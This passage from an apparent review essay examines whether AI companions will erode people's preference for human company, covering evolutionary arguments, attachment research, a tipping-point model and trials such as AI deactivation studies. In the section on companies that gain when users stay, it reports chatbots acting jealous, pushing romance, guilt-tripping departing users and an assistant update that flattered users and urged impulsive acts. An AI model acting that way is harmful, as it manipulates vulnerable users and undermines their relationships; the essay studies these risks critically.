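When Imas said that people who prefer humans would have more children, Patel replied that it "depends on how the reproduction is happening". Imas conceded the point and limited the argument to a world where people reproduce as they do today.

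Marriage for love has never been the only way to start a family, and some people already have children without a romantic partner. A single woman can use a sperm donor. Two friends can agree to raise a child together, and each of them could have an AI lover. Co-parents who expect no romance from each other might quarrel less than many couples do. Artificial wombs, if anyone builds them, would let a single man have a child without a surrogate. Robots that could look after a baby at night would remove much of the remaining need for a second adult.

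Childcare may be the hardest part to replace. Adserà (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, cites a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain, who estimated that within a decade machines could take over 44% of the time spent on housework but only 28% of the time spent on care. Adserà leaves open whether parents would accept robot carers for their children. Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, writes in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?* that no robot can yet replace a human babysitter.

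Hess also expects AI companions to reduce births by drawing young people away from dating. If births fell equally among all kinds of people, the population would shrink but its makeup would stay the same. For selection to favour people who prefer humans, births would have to fall mainly among those who are content with AI. Imas's argument therefore depends on the decline Hess fears, and the more uneven that decline, the faster the preference for humans would spread.

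Donors, co-parenting and robot nurses would make the fall less uneven. They could even reverse it, since people who don't have to find a partner first can start a family earlier. But people who choose these routes would still have to want children.

### Wanting children and wanting company

Sex used to lead to children whether or not people wanted them. Now that contraception is reliable, many people who love company and have plenty of partners have no children. Abdellaoui and colleagues mention that only about 1% of people report no desire for sex, while more than 20% of adults in a representative sample from Michigan did not want children. Selection may therefore now favour the wish for children more directly than the wish for company.

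The wish for children and the wish for company overlap to some extent. Özoruç, Vermunt and colleagues (2025), in *Big Five Personality Traits and Trajectories of Fertility Expectations*, followed 5,231 Dutch people who had no children at the start. Those who steadily expected to become parents were more extraverted and more agreeable than some of the other groups. But expecting children also depends on expecting to find a partner, which is easier for extraverts, so this finding does not show that sociable people want children more.

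A version of the breeder's equation covers traits that share some of their genes. Suppose, again as an illustration, that wanting children and wanting company both have a heritability of 0.3, and that the genetic correlation between them is 0.2, where 1 would mean that the same genes affect both in the same way. If the 30% of people who least want children have none, the wish for children rises by 0.15 standard deviations per generation, but the wish for company rises by only 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03. At that rate, the wish for company takes 1,000 years to rise by one standard deviation, compared with 200 years when selection acts on it directly.

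Wanting to raise children is itself a wish for human company, at least for people who would not accept an AI child instead. Selection should preserve that part of the preference for human company even if donors and artificial wombs become common. But it could produce people who are devoted to their children and otherwise happy to confide in machines.

### If people stop dying

Trammell replied to Imas that having fewer children might not matter much in the long run for people who can live forever. Trammell was thinking of rich people who never tire of what machines can give them, and who therefore save and invest more than those who would rather spend on human company.

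Suppose 100 people who are indifferent to human company have no children. With ordinary lifespans, they all die within a century. Now suppose nobody dies, and another 100 people, who prefer humans, have 100 children, who have 100 children in turn, and so on every 30 years. After 300 years, the indifferent group still makes up one-twelfth of the population. If the two groups started with equal wealth, and the indifferent group's wealth grew one percentage point a year faster, it would by then own about 95% of their combined wealth. Imas agreed that living forever was "key" and would change the argument.

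## The view that AI companions will wear the preference down

AI companions could weaken the wish for human company within a lifetime, while natural selection would need centuries to strengthen it. The companions could also keep the wish from developing in children who grow up with them. The best-known person to warn of these effects is Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT who has studied how people relate to computers since the late 1970s. Her book *Artificial Intimacy* came out at the end of September 2026, and within days she spoke of a "state of emergency", according to MIT News' *ChatGPT Doesn’t Love You*.

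In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle describes a retreat from talking into texting that is now becoming "the death of conversation itself", but she also thinks people can turn back. Others want early regulation. One was about 75% confident that unregulated AI partners would harm society on the scale of social media, and wanted to stop romance apps from signing up most people under 30. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) are more careful and present most of their claims as hypotheses for others to test.

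### Signals stronger than the real thing

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In the mid-twentieth century, the biologist Niko Tinbergen offered chicks a red knitting needle with three white bands painted around it, and they responded to it more strongly than to an accurate model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also found that songbirds that lay small, pale, speckled eggs preferred to sit on a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, even though it was so large that they kept sliding off.

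Biologists call the needle and the dummy egg supernormal stimuli, artificial cues that trigger an evolved response more strongly than natural ones do. Gull chicks had never needed to tell a parent's bill from a knitting needle, so a simple rule of pecking at red and contrast had served them well. The details were messier than textbooks suggest. *Tinbergen revisited* points out that in Tinbergen's original data, chicks pecked more at a bill with a black patch than at one with a red patch.

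People also respond socially to very crude cues. In the 1960s the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that mostly turned a user's statements into questions. Gleick recounts in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend* that Weizenbaum's secretary knew how it worked and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Turkle saw something similar in children with Tamagotchis, 1990s toys that needed feeding and cleaning, and concluded that people come to love whatever they look after.

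Modern companions offer far more than ELIZA did. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, analyses them with attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. An attached person tries to stay close to the other, suffers when separated, turns to the other for comfort, and gains confidence from the bond to do other things. De Freitas finds all four signs in users of AI companions, though the evidence for the last is thin. De Freitas also argues that AI companions provoke attachment unusually strongly because they answer, seem to understand, take the user's side, don't judge and are always available. Friends do some of this, but they are often busy and sometimes disapprove.

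In one study that De Freitas describes, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, though less than losing a pet. But people who keep using Replika are presumably those it suits best. The same researchers also questioned ChatGPT users, who ranked it below every human relationship, even those with strangers. Since most of the companion users in Elon's survey talk to ChatGPT, its users are a better guide than Replika's to what ordinary people feel now.

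De Freitas's more original argument is about giving care. Friends and pets need things from us, and an AI can act as if it does too. If it sounds hurt when a widow says goodnight, she may stay because she feels responsible for it, whether or not it comforts her. The attention she gives it might otherwise have gone to a neighbour. De Freitas predicts that such guilt will help explain which users withdraw from other people, even among those who seek the same amount of comfort from their AI, but nobody has tested this yet.

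Exaggerated signals don't always get a stronger response, even among birds. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest sounds like a whole brood when it begs, and the warblers work harder to feed it. But barn swallows, which rarely host cuckoos, did not bring more food when researchers played them cuckoo calls, and the males brought less, according to *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*.

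People have also lived with supernormal stimuli for decades. Sweets and crisps are cheap, yet people still cook dinner and pay for restaurant meals. Pornography is free, yet people still want lovers. This is only partly reassuring, because junk food changed what people eat even though they still want proper meals. AI companions could likewise take up many evenings even if most users still preferred people. They also imitate more of a relationship than pornography does, since they can talk with users about their lives, for example by asking how an interview went.

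### Company that never gets tired

A friend who has just worked a double shift may not want to hear about your problems with your landlord, but a chatbot will respond at any hour. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) attributes part of the appeal to the fact that users don't have to fear rejection or offer support in return. Turkle worries that people then expect the same of one another. "We start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver," she said in Hayes's *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (2026).

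The advocate of regulation told a story about how this might happen. A young man who struggles to find a girlfriend tries an AI one on his friends' advice and stops looking for women. After a year he feels he is missing real life and leaves the AI. But the women he later dates reply late, cancel plans and seem dull by comparison. AI partners have meanwhile improved, so he goes back and is fairly content, though sad that he will have no children. The man wants a human partner enough to give up the AI, but his attempt fails because his standards have changed.

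Dating apps may have made the preference for human partners easier to wear down. A Financial Times columnist argues in The Irish Times' *Is this the way the world ends?* that the apps encourage people to keep swiping for a better match, and an AI partner with no annoying domestic habits raises the standard further. Nobody knows how many people this would affect. *Don’t Talk to People Like They’re Chatbots* (2024) leaves open whether companions will harm the relationships of one user in a billion or of a large share of them.

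A 2025 survey of American teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, gives mixed evidence. It found that 31% rated conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with friends, but 80% of users put human friendships first. A third had chosen an AI over a person for a serious conversation, though the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI Companion Piece* that this figure counts anyone who had done so even once.

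People can get used to a thing and still find it hard to do without. Few people feel grateful for central heating, but most would find a cold house harder to bear than their grandparents did. Someone who is delighted when an AI companion first remembers her sister's name may likewise take it for granted by the tenth week. If companions are like central heating, her standards will stay higher even after the excitement fades.

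A better reason for doubt is that people don't judge all company by one standard. A dog is always pleased to see its owner, but few owners think their husbands are cold by comparison. An AI companion would make a husband look worse only if it seemed like the same kind of company. Some users already see AI companions that way, but people who treat an AI as a clever, polite tool may never make the comparison.

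### Losing the knack of getting on with people

Turkle writes about an eight-year-old in Chicago who uses one phone to talk to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT, so both seem to him to be personalities he can reach by phone. Only his grandparents can be hurt by what he says. Turkle thinks people learn to understand each other through the awkwardness of dealing with someone who has needs and moods of their own. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes her as writing that children who grow up with chatbots "won't develop the capacity for human reciprocity". Teachers have told her about pupils who can't seem to put themselves in another child's place.

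Knox and colleagues suggest how particular features of AI companions might have this effect. If a companion stays warm however badly its user behaves, the user gets no signal to behave better and may lose patience with people who object. Users can also sometimes edit a companion or restore an earlier version of it. After a quarrel, someone could return the companion to how it was the day before, and so never learn to apologise or forgive.

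A person who is bad at making up after quarrels will have worse friendships and so more reason to choose the AI, which could leave them even worse at making up. But someone who avoids people because dinners with them end badly might still prefer people if the dinners went well, so this isn't quite the loss of a preference for humans in the strict sense. That person needs practice or help, which someone who has stopped caring whether their company is human does not want.

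Turkle's evidence comes largely from interviews and teachers' impressions, and she raised a similar alarm about phones and texting in 2015. Five years later, the pandemic gave people unlimited time to communicate through screens, and she recalls that "more than anything, we missed each other". Years of texting had not removed people's desire to be together. Companions can also provide practice, and 18% of the teenagers in the Common Sense survey used them to rehearse social situations. A shy boy who rehearses asking someone to a dance may be more likely to ask. Gallup found that most young people with AI companions also have a close friend in person, so they still have someone who can disagree with them.

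### Companies that gain when users stay

Friendships between people end when someone moves away, marries, loses interest or dies. An AI companion can last for as long as its user pays, and this lack of a natural ending is one of the four traits that Knox and colleagues analyse most closely. Another is the urge to protect the AI. Some Replika users report feeling guilty at the thought of deleting their companion or leaving it idle, and one worried about what would become of it if he could no longer talk to it.

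A third is attachment anxiety, which in a companion looks like neediness and jealousy. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the reporter Kevin Roose that he was not happily married and really loved the chatbot. A Replika user reported that their companion had said several times that it would rather the user dated nobody else. Such behaviour is most directly relevant to the preference for humans because it discourages people from seeing anyone else.

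A companion may act jealous without anyone having planned it. Language models learn from text that includes plenty of jealous lovers, and if a company then trains its model to keep people talking, that training may reinforce jealous replies because they work. The result can still look deliberate. According to De Freitas, an audit of five large companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave. One companion replied to a goodbye with "I exist solely for you, remember?" In an experiment, such tactics made people stay longer.

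Companions can also push to deepen a relationship. A woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had not asked her companion for anything romantic before it ended an essay by thanking "my human partner". When she asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she agreed. Some companies charge a monthly subscription for the extra memory that lets a companion recall earlier conversations.

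Knox and colleagues also blame products that serve people's immediate wishes rather than the ones they would endorse on reflection. Businesses that charge a monthly fee for companionship have a reason to build such products.

Companions could instead be designed to encourage people to spend time with each other. Knox and colleagues propose one that grows more independent over time, so that its user feels free to leave. Some Tamagotchis already did something similar, finding a Tamagotchi partner and moving out if a child raised them well. Mowshowitz thinks many customers would choose a companion that encouraged them to make friends and go outside, and that a company could earn a good reputation by selling one. The investor and writer Byrne Hobart replied that people would leave it for one "who loves them just the way they are", and Mowshowitz conceded that some would.

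Both are probably right about different moments. A parent choosing for a child, or an adult making a New Year's resolution, might well pick the companion that nags, but the same adult might not when alone at midnight after a bad date. Much could depend on who chooses and whether the choice is easy to reverse.

Makers of general assistants have less reason to hold on to lonely users, since people also pay them for help with work, but they can still release models that flatter users. OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o because it flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company later acknowledged that training for engagement can make flattery worse. The fourth trait, that a company can shut a companion down, helps preserve the preference for people. Users who lose a companion may grieve, but they may also conclude that people are safer to rely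 on.

### When fewer people are available

These mechanisms all work on one person at a time, but other people's use of AI also affects you. If your friends spend their evenings with AI, you have fewer people to see, even if your own feelings have not changed.

Suppose that an evening of human company is worth 10 multiplied by the share of other people who are available for it, and that an evening with an AI is worth 4. The numbers are invented, but they show how such a situation behaves:

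| Share of others available | Worth of human company | Worth of AI company | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 4 | Humans |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | Humans |
| 40% | 4 | 4 | Equal |
| 30% | 3 | 4 | AI |
| 0% | 0 | 4 | AI |

If half of other people are available, human company is the better choice, so people who had been staying in with an AI start going out. That makes human company better still, until everyone chooses it. If only 30% are available, those 30% do better by staying in with an AI, and soon nobody is available. The tipping point is 40% availability, and the two stable outcomes are that everyone chooses people or everyone chooses AI.

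Everyone gets 10 in the first outcome and 4 in the second. But once everyone has chosen AI, nobody can do better by going out alone, because there is no one to meet. They could all keep choosing AI even though they would all prefer the first outcome.

If the AI improves until an evening with it is worth 7, the tipping point rises to 70%. But if everyone is still choosing people, human company is still worth 10, so nobody switches. A survey taken then would find the preference for humans as strong as ever. Yet a shock that kept four in ten people at home for a while, such as another pandemic, would now tip everyone towards AI. The same shock would have done no lasting harm when the AI was worth 4. Once an evening with an AI is worth more than 10, everyone ends up choosing AI, even without a shock.

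The illustration makes collapse too easy in some ways. It assumes that halving the number of available people halves the worth of human company, but most people need only a few friends. If human company is instead worth 10 times the square root of the share available, the tipping point for an AI worth 4 falls from 40% to 16%. People also differ, and if 45% of them would always choose humans, human company in the original version would never be worth less than 4.5. That is more than the AI's 4, so the others would drift back. The relevant share is also the share among people you might befriend, so a village or a church could keep up its social life even if the city around it did not.

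Scarcity might also make human company more valuable, as Imas's argument about exclusivity implies. This need not contradict the tipping point, since company can be both harder to find and more meaningful when found. It may mean more partly because a friend can say no. When a busy friend gives up an evening to see you, you can tell that you matter to them. Turkle makes a related point that chatbots have no life for the user to be part of and risk nothing by listening. A developer could build a companion that sometimes refuses, but the user would know that it had nothing else to do.

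## Whether time with AI replaces time with people

A tipping point like that can arise only if time with AI replaces time with people. An hour with a chatbot might instead replace an hour of watching television or lying awake. If Turkle is right, people who take to AI companions should spend less time with other people, but if most people firmly prefer humans, AI should mostly fill hours when no human was available. This is the first disagreement between the views that researchers can already test.

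Researchers have tested whether time with AI replaces time with people by measuring three outcomes that are easily confused: loneliness, time spent with people, and wanting people's company. A student can be lonely in a crowded hall of residence. A new mother can miss her friends but not see them for a month. An AI could also make a widower less lonely and therefore less likely to join the bowls club. Only wanting people's company bears directly on whether people still prefer humans, and researchers have measured it least.

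### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* (2026), and 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured intensity of use (how far users had built chatbots into their daily lives), how much users turned to chatbots for company, and how freely they confided in them. Users who scored higher on any of these measures at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, with standardized coefficients of −0.17 for intensity of use, −0.14 for company and −0.15 for confiding.

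A coefficient of −0.17 means that someone whose use was one standard deviation more intense than average spent about a sixth of a standard deviation less time with people. This link is modest and, if nothing else were involved, would account for about 3% of the variation in how much time these users spent with people.

Users who spent more time with people also had higher well-being. Taken at face value, the estimates for intensity of use suggest that lower in-person contact explains only about a quarter of the link between heavier use and lower well-being, although the researchers conclude that it "mainly explained" why heavy users were worse off. The path through in-person time is about −0.02 (−0.17 × 0.14), and the link that remains after allowing for it is −0.06, which was not statistically significant.

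The study also can't show that chatbots reduced people's in-person time, because the researchers asked about that time only at follow-up. Suppose Ana has spent an hour a day with people for years, and Ben three hours a day. Ana starts using Character.AI more than Ben does because her evenings are empty. A survey a year later would find that the heavier user spends less time with people, although neither of them has cut back.

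Another difficulty is that about 63% of the original sample didn't return, mostly because they no longer used the website through which the researchers had recruited them. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. The researchers adjusted for this, but they couldn't fully account for things they hadn't measured, such as a new relationship that left someone no time for surveys.

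Of the 439 who did return, 108 had stopped using the chatbots, so heavy use doesn't always last. But among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots as some form of company rose from 173 to 217.

In a longitudinal study published in *Psychological Science* in 2026, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn asked both whether turning to AI for companionship predicts later loneliness and whether loneliness predicts turning to AI. Zhang and colleagues count the study among those that link AI companionship to worse social outcomes. Knowing which came first helps establish cause, but something else, such as a divorce, could still lead to both loneliness and AI use.

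### Taking AI away

Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, chosen at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT histories for lapses.

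The table gives the differences between the two groups in standard deviations. A positive number means the outcome rose more, or fell less, among people who went without AI for two weeks.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Could chance easily explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | No (p = 0.03) |
| Feeling supported by others | +0.10 | No (p = 0.02) |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | No (p = 0.02) |
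| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | Possibly (p = 0.08) |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | Yes (p = 0.58) |

These effects are small. If both groups had started out equally lonely, a difference of 0.10 would leave the average person in the two-week group less lonely than about 54% of the one-day group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. But the gap in time spent socialising widened over the two weeks.

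Most of these people were giving up a source of recipes, shopping tips and ideas for work rather than a companion, and some of them asked relatives or colleagues instead. About 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in their conversations. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 19% of the answers described seeking more contact with others, and 8% mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have got from AI, but 42% reported little or no change.

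AI can replace time with people even if nobody comes to prefer it. Suppose a man used to ring his mother to ask how long to roast a chicken, and now asks ChatGPT. He doesn't prefer ChatGPT's company to hers, but he misses the rest of the call, when they would have talked about his sister's new job. Turkle's worries about attachment and raised expectations don't cover this case, which may be the most common one, since far more people use AI for practical tasks than for companionship.

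The trial is also mildly reassuring about the preference for human company. Users saw more people within days of losing access to AI, so the change in their habits was reversible. If AI had destroyed their wish for company, losing access should have given them more free time but no more contact with people.

Participants knew they were giving up AI, so those who expected a detox to help may have reported that it did. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group was still less lonely than the others (by 0.16 standard deviations) and said they were using AI less. But about half of the original participants shared their ChatGPT records, which showed no significant difference in use, though there may have been too few people to detect one. If participants exaggerated the change in their AI use, they may also have exaggerated the change in their loneliness.

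More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%). If mostly people with busy social lives dropped out of the one-day group, those who remained would be lonelier on average than the original group. The researchers reweighted their data to allow for uneven dropout and got similar results.

People who spent more time with AI each day did not benefit more from stopping, but people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer did. This doesn't fit the idea that AI simply takes up time people would otherwise spend with each other. Perhaps the benefit depends on how many small, everyday questions someone has stopped asking other people, a change that would take months or years to build up.

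### Giving people an AI to talk to

Other researchers have done the reverse and assigned people to talk to an AI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a way to chat (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or their own choice).

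Across these groups, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. One would expect this if AI relieves the loneliness that prompts people to socialise. But every group used AI, so the holidays or the time of year may have caused both changes.

The trial's best-known result is that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start. Participants chose how long to talk, so this part of the study was not randomized. Someone whose friend had just moved away might have talked to ChatGPT for longer that month, and might have ended the month lonelier even without it.

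Participants also spent little time with the chatbot, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. That is too little to displace much time with friends. If chatbot use this brief does reduce socialising, it must do so by changing what people feel like doing afterwards.

The randomly assigned conditions made little difference to socialising on average. People using either of the chatbot's two voices were slightly less lonely than those using text, and those with the expressive voice may have socialised a little more (p = 0.09). These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot most.

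*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it matters how much an AI acts like a friend. In the study, 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's behaviour by adding or subtracting varying amounts of a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, in its internal calculations. At one extreme the model was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a keen interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one setting and to conversations about either their emotions or British politics.

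The friendlier settings made people more attached. They were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their intention to seek AI companionship in future was also about 6 points higher. Participants found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They liked a moderately friendly AI best, and making it as friendly as possible made them like it less.

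About 23% of participants came to miss the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly AI, one more developed this pattern than if they had discussed politics with a cold AI.

None of this showed up in participants' relations with other people. The researchers combined loneliness and social connectedness into a single score for social health, and the friendly versions changed it by 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.10. A month of friendly AI is therefore unlikely to have done much more social harm than a month of cold AI. But if both kinds kept people from their friends equally, this comparison would miss it. The researchers also followed 1,506 other people who talked to the AI only once, but they didn't randomly assign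 people to one conversation or a month of them.

The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2024), whose title is its conclusion. In one experiment, the researchers measured people's loneliness before and after they spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, a chatbot posing as a human, another participant, YouTube or only their own thoughts. They recruited 601 people but analysed 296, mainly because many misunderstood a question about the procedure. They report that including everyone gave similar results.

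Even if the relief is real, it is weak evidence about whether AI replaces time with people. The researchers told everyone to avoid any other social activity during the 15 minutes, so nobody could choose the AI over a friend. The relief may or may not lead people to seek less company afterward.

### How it happens, according to users

Interviews and forum posts can help show how displacement happens, but they can't show how common it is, because the people in them chose to talk about their AI companions.

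Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had been in a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Six of the relationships had already ended. Participants said the relationship had taught them social skills and given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. They also described it as a drug they couldn't quit, and said it had left them less interested in romance with people. These effects may all come from higher standards. A woman who no longer puts up with contempt from a boyfriend is better off, but if she also no longer puts up with tiredness, she may go a long time without a partner.

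The largest group of such accounts is on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 27,000 members. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the forum's 1,506 top-ranked posts. Only 1.1% reported replacing human relationships with AI, while 4.3% showed signs of avoiding real relationships. In 4.1%, the writer had a human partner who knew about the AI.

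The study's percentages count posts, not people, so the 1% figure doesn't show how many of these users have replaced people with AI. Many of the posts share pictures of AI partners or complain about software updates. Someone who left her husband for a chatbot might write about its new voice and never mention him. The 72% figure for single users has the same problem, because it includes every post that didn't mention a partner. A second language model also agreed only moderately with the first about how to classify the posts.

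About 9% of the posts discussed effects on human relationships. Of all posts, 3.1% described an improvement, 2.0% described damage, and 4.0% were neutral or mixed. One user with borderline personality disorder, who finds people exhausting, wrote that talking to an AI was restful and left more energy for human friends. Another compared choosing AI over men to choosing filet mignon over a petrol-station hot dog. That user is comparing quality, and might go back to men if they met better ones.

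Using AI as a coach or guardian may interfere more with the rest of life than using it as a romantic partner. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 8,207 accounts of dealings with AI companions, taken from seven Reddit forums. Signs of disruption, including damage to offline relationships and personal goals, appeared in 25% of the accounts where the AI acted as a coach and 19% of those where it acted as a guardian. Accounts of AI romantic partners stood out more for strong attachment and for using the AI to manage moods. The percentages are rough because software inferred all this from what people wrote, but they fit the finding by Zhao and colleagues that a useful AI can come between people even when it isn't a romantic partner.

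Attachment to an AI may also be easy to transfer. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, participants' views of the chatbot began to resemble their views of their own companions. So if a company shuts down a companion, its users may well replace it with another AI rather than with a person.

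### People who were isolated to begin with

AI can't replace time with friends for someone who has none. An hour with a chatbot may be pure gain for a housebound man whom nobody visits, but it could also remove his last reason to ring his brother.

The trial by Fang and colleagues offers a little evidence for the gloomier possibility. Among people who already socialised little, those assigned to personal conversations with ChatGPT ended up socialising less than those who could choose their topics. But the researchers made a great many comparisons, and a few will look significant by chance, so this result (p = 0.02) is too weak a basis for advising lonely people.

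Lonely people seem to be drawn to companion apps. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of App Store reviews of Replika mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of reviews of ChatGPT. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) found that the Replika users who felt closer to their AI than to a close friend also felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which may mean that they were more withdrawn than most people.

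Loneliness also seems to make people talk for longer. In logs from an older chatbot, Cleverbot, De Freitas and colleagues found that conversations in which users expressed loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for other conversations. Fang's and Zhang's teams both found that heavy users were worse off, but some of that link probably arises because lonely people use chatbots more, rather than because chatbots make them lonely.

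A good test would recruit isolated and sociable people in equal numbers and randomly assign some of each to go without AI. Zhao and colleagues had the right design, but they compared people by how much and how long they had used AI, not by how much company they had at the start. Their participants also mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. Two weeks without AI might lead an isolated person who relies on it for company to spend more time with people, or it might only make them feel much worse.

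### Whether users still want people

None of these trials measured the wish for human company directly. The table shows what each of the main studies did measure:

| Study | Loneliness | Time or contact with people | Wanting people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, within a well-being score | Yes, but only at follow-up | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
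| Kirk and colleagues | Yes, combined with connectedness | Yes, combined with loneliness | No, but asked about wanting AI |
| De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment | Yes | No | No |

Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing whether AI replaces human company, since they asked whether people meant to seek AI companionship in future. But people may want more AI companionship without wanting less human company. Researchers need to ask about both to tell whether one is replacing the other.

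An experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2026, has the same gap. They made the relevant comparison, between a highly supportive chatbot and a randomly chosen human peer, but they tested which reduced loneliness more, not which people preferred. A person could find the chatbot more soothing and still want the peer, or the reverse.

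A paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), which Zhao and colleagues cite, bears more directly on Turkle's fear. According to its title, flattering AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. If that holds up, it is one way people could come to want each other less.

The preference for people over AI wouldn't be hard to measure. Researchers could offer participants a free half-hour with either a friend or an AI, before and after a month of using AI, and see whether the number who chose the friend changed. They could also vary how much they pay participants for each option, to find out how much money people would give up to spend the time with the friend. A comparison group that didn't use AI during the month would show how much choices change anyway.

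Even that might miss what Turkle fears most, because the longest of these randomized trials had people talk to an AI for four weeks, and the participants were adults who had learned to want other people's company before AI companions existed.

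## Whether people want humans as such or only what humans do best

Ruth and Carla both take their troubles to friends rather than a chatbot. Ruth does so because she finds chatbots glib, and Carla because she wants to talk to a person. A survey would record the same preference for both women, but if chatbots stop being glib, only Ruth will start using one.

How long the preference for people lasts therefore depends on how many of the people who hold it are like Ruth. Researchers can start to find out by showing people the same words and changing only who they believe wrote them.

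### The same words under two labels

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, took 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up. People had written half of them and GPT-4 the other half. The researchers told some readers that humans had written the advice, told others that an AI had, and told a third group nothing. These are the average scores for quality, out of 5, from 641 readers:

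| Who really wrote it | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| AI | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

The columns show the effect of the writing and the rows show the effect of the label. The AI's advice scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher under either label. The AI label lowered scores by at most 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant by the researchers' standard. When both were labeled truthfully, the AI's advice still scored higher, 3.91 to 3.64.

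But the researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the participants because they couldn't correctly recall what they'd been told about the author. In a second experiment, with 500 readers, every page repeated the label beside a small picture of a person or a robot. This time the AI label lowered the quality score by 0.3 points, which was still less than the 0.6 points the AI's better writing added. Readers also thought the author shared less of the friend's feelings when the label said AI.

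Those readers were judging advice meant for someone else. The label seems to matter more reliably when people seek support for their own troubles. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but each was labelled as coming from either an AI or another participant. People who believed a human had written theirs found it more empathic by 0.34 standard deviations, which puts the average person in that group above about 63% of the other group. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. People also found a "human" reply less empathic if they suspected an AI had helped with it.

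In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had already varied both who wrote a message and who recipients were told had written it. Messages from the AI made people feel more heard than messages from untrained humans, but believing that a message came from an AI made them feel less heard. Wakslak said in a news release from USC (2024), the team's university, that the two effects were about the same size and cancelled each other out.

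So the human premium could last forever and still stop determining what people choose. Suppose Carla values a reply at its quality plus a bonus of 2 if a person wrote it. If the person's reply has a quality of 5, she would prefer an AI's reply with a quality above 7, even though the bonus hasn't changed. She may always value a human reply more than the same words from a machine, yet one day choose the machine's reply because it is so much better.

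Feeling close to someone resembles friendship more than admiring a message does. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions with a partner they believed was live. The researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance from six people and from Google's PaLM 2, which played six invented students. Afterwards, each student rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles.

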